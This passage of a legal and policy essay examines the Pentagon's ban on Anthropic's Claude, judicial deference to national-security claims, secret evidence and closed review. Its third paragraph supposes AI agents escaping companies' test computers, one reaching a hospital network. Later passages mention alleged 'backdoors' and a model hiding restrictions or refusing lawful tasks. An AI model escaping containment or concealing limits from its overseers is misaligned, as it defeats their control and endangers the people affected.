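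Some of this has an innocent explanation. Hegseth let Claude stay in use for up to six more months, but removing it overnight might have disrupted operations. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed only the narrower designation, which fits a security purpose better than a ban on all commercial dealings. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time. The majority also doubted that the designation had done much harm, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion.

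The last sign of pretext is unequal treatment. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic, although the government concedes that Claude is no riskier than other models. But the best comparison would be with a company that refused the same term and kept quiet about it. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so nobody knows how he would have treated a company that refused quietly. The June export order against Anthropic can also be compared with the milder request to OpenAI two weeks later, but the order concerned a particular flaw in one model.

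Comparisons would be easier in some disputes about catastrophic risk. Suppose AI agents escape from the test computers of three companies in the same month, and a regulator suspends only the company whose chief executive has been campaigning against him. The danger is real in all three cases, so the court would ask why the other two companies are still operating. The regulator might have a good answer, for example that only the suspended company's agent got into a hospital's network.

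### Should judges defer?

The government told the D.C. Circuit that courts should defer most to predictions about national security, according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*. Judges know little about weapons, and soldiers may die if a judge wrongly dismisses a warning. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that courts should review such cases but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Retaliation claims could also become too easy to bring. Every large AI developer comments on AI policy, so each could describe almost any safety order as retaliation, and a company expecting an order could criticise its regulator in advance to support such a claim.

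But a court that accepts every prediction gives officials a simple way to silence critics. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. National Law Review suggests that the government could even designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures also discouraged debate among the people who best understand the potential for "catastrophic misuse". If the government punishes such people, it is less likely to hear about the next danger in time.

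Courts have also regretted deferring to the government's claims of danger. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. About forty years later, a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction because government lawyers had withheld reports that contradicted the claim.

Judges can defer to the government's assessment of a danger and still examine why it acted against a particular company. They are poorly placed to predict how a weapon will perform, but they routinely decide whether an employer's stated reason for firing someone is the true one. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). It agreed that the commerce secretary had the power to add a citizenship question to the census, but it sent the decision back because his stated reason appeared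 to be "contrived". An AI company would still have to produce evidence that the government was punishing it for its speech, and officials' angry posts alone might not be enough. If the company produced that evidence, the government would have to prove that it would have taken the same step against a company that had said nothing.

### Secret evidence and urgent orders

The government may say it cannot reveal its proof. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would reveal military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted this without any judge reading the report. In 2000, one victim's daughter found the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment.

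A judge can avoid that mistake by reading the documents in private. The law under which Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit already allows the government to file classified material for the judges alone. But the company then has no chance to contradict that material, a problem Justice Gorsuch noted in *TikTok*. A judge who read only a memo claiming that Claude had "backdoors" might have believed it, whereas Anthropic's engineers could explain that they had no access to a delivered model.

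A company can be given a chance to respond even when some of the evidence against it is secret. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to give up wind farms near a naval site, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government must at least show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. In criminal trials, judges can approve unclassified summaries of secret documents. The government can also let lawyers with security clearances read the originals. Using cleared lawyers would be practical for a company like Anthropic, which held a Top Secret facility clearance when Hegseth called it a risk.

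Closed review would not have resolved the Anthropic dispute, because the most important evidence of motive was in public posts and an unclassified memo. Closed review would matter more if officials relied on secret tests showing that a model could design a pathogen.

When delay is dangerous, the government can issue the order first and present its evidence soon afterwards. Section 4713 lets officials postpone notice to a supplier for an urgent security reason, but then requires notice only "as soon as practicable". Congress could set a firmer limit, similar to the short hold that *Freedman* allows, by making the order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the government had given its evidence to a judge. It could also require officials to write down their reasons before announcing a decision, and hold them to those reasons in court. The Pentagon would then have had to defend Michael's claim that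 Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Instead, its lawyers switched to the theory that the company might hide restrictions in a future model.

A judge could also appoint an independent expert with a security clearance to test the model. The tests could show whether it refused lawful military tasks in realistic conditions, though they could not prove that it had no hidden limits. The expert should run the same tests on competitors' models. If those models refused just as often, the government would have to explain why it had excluded only the company that criticised it.
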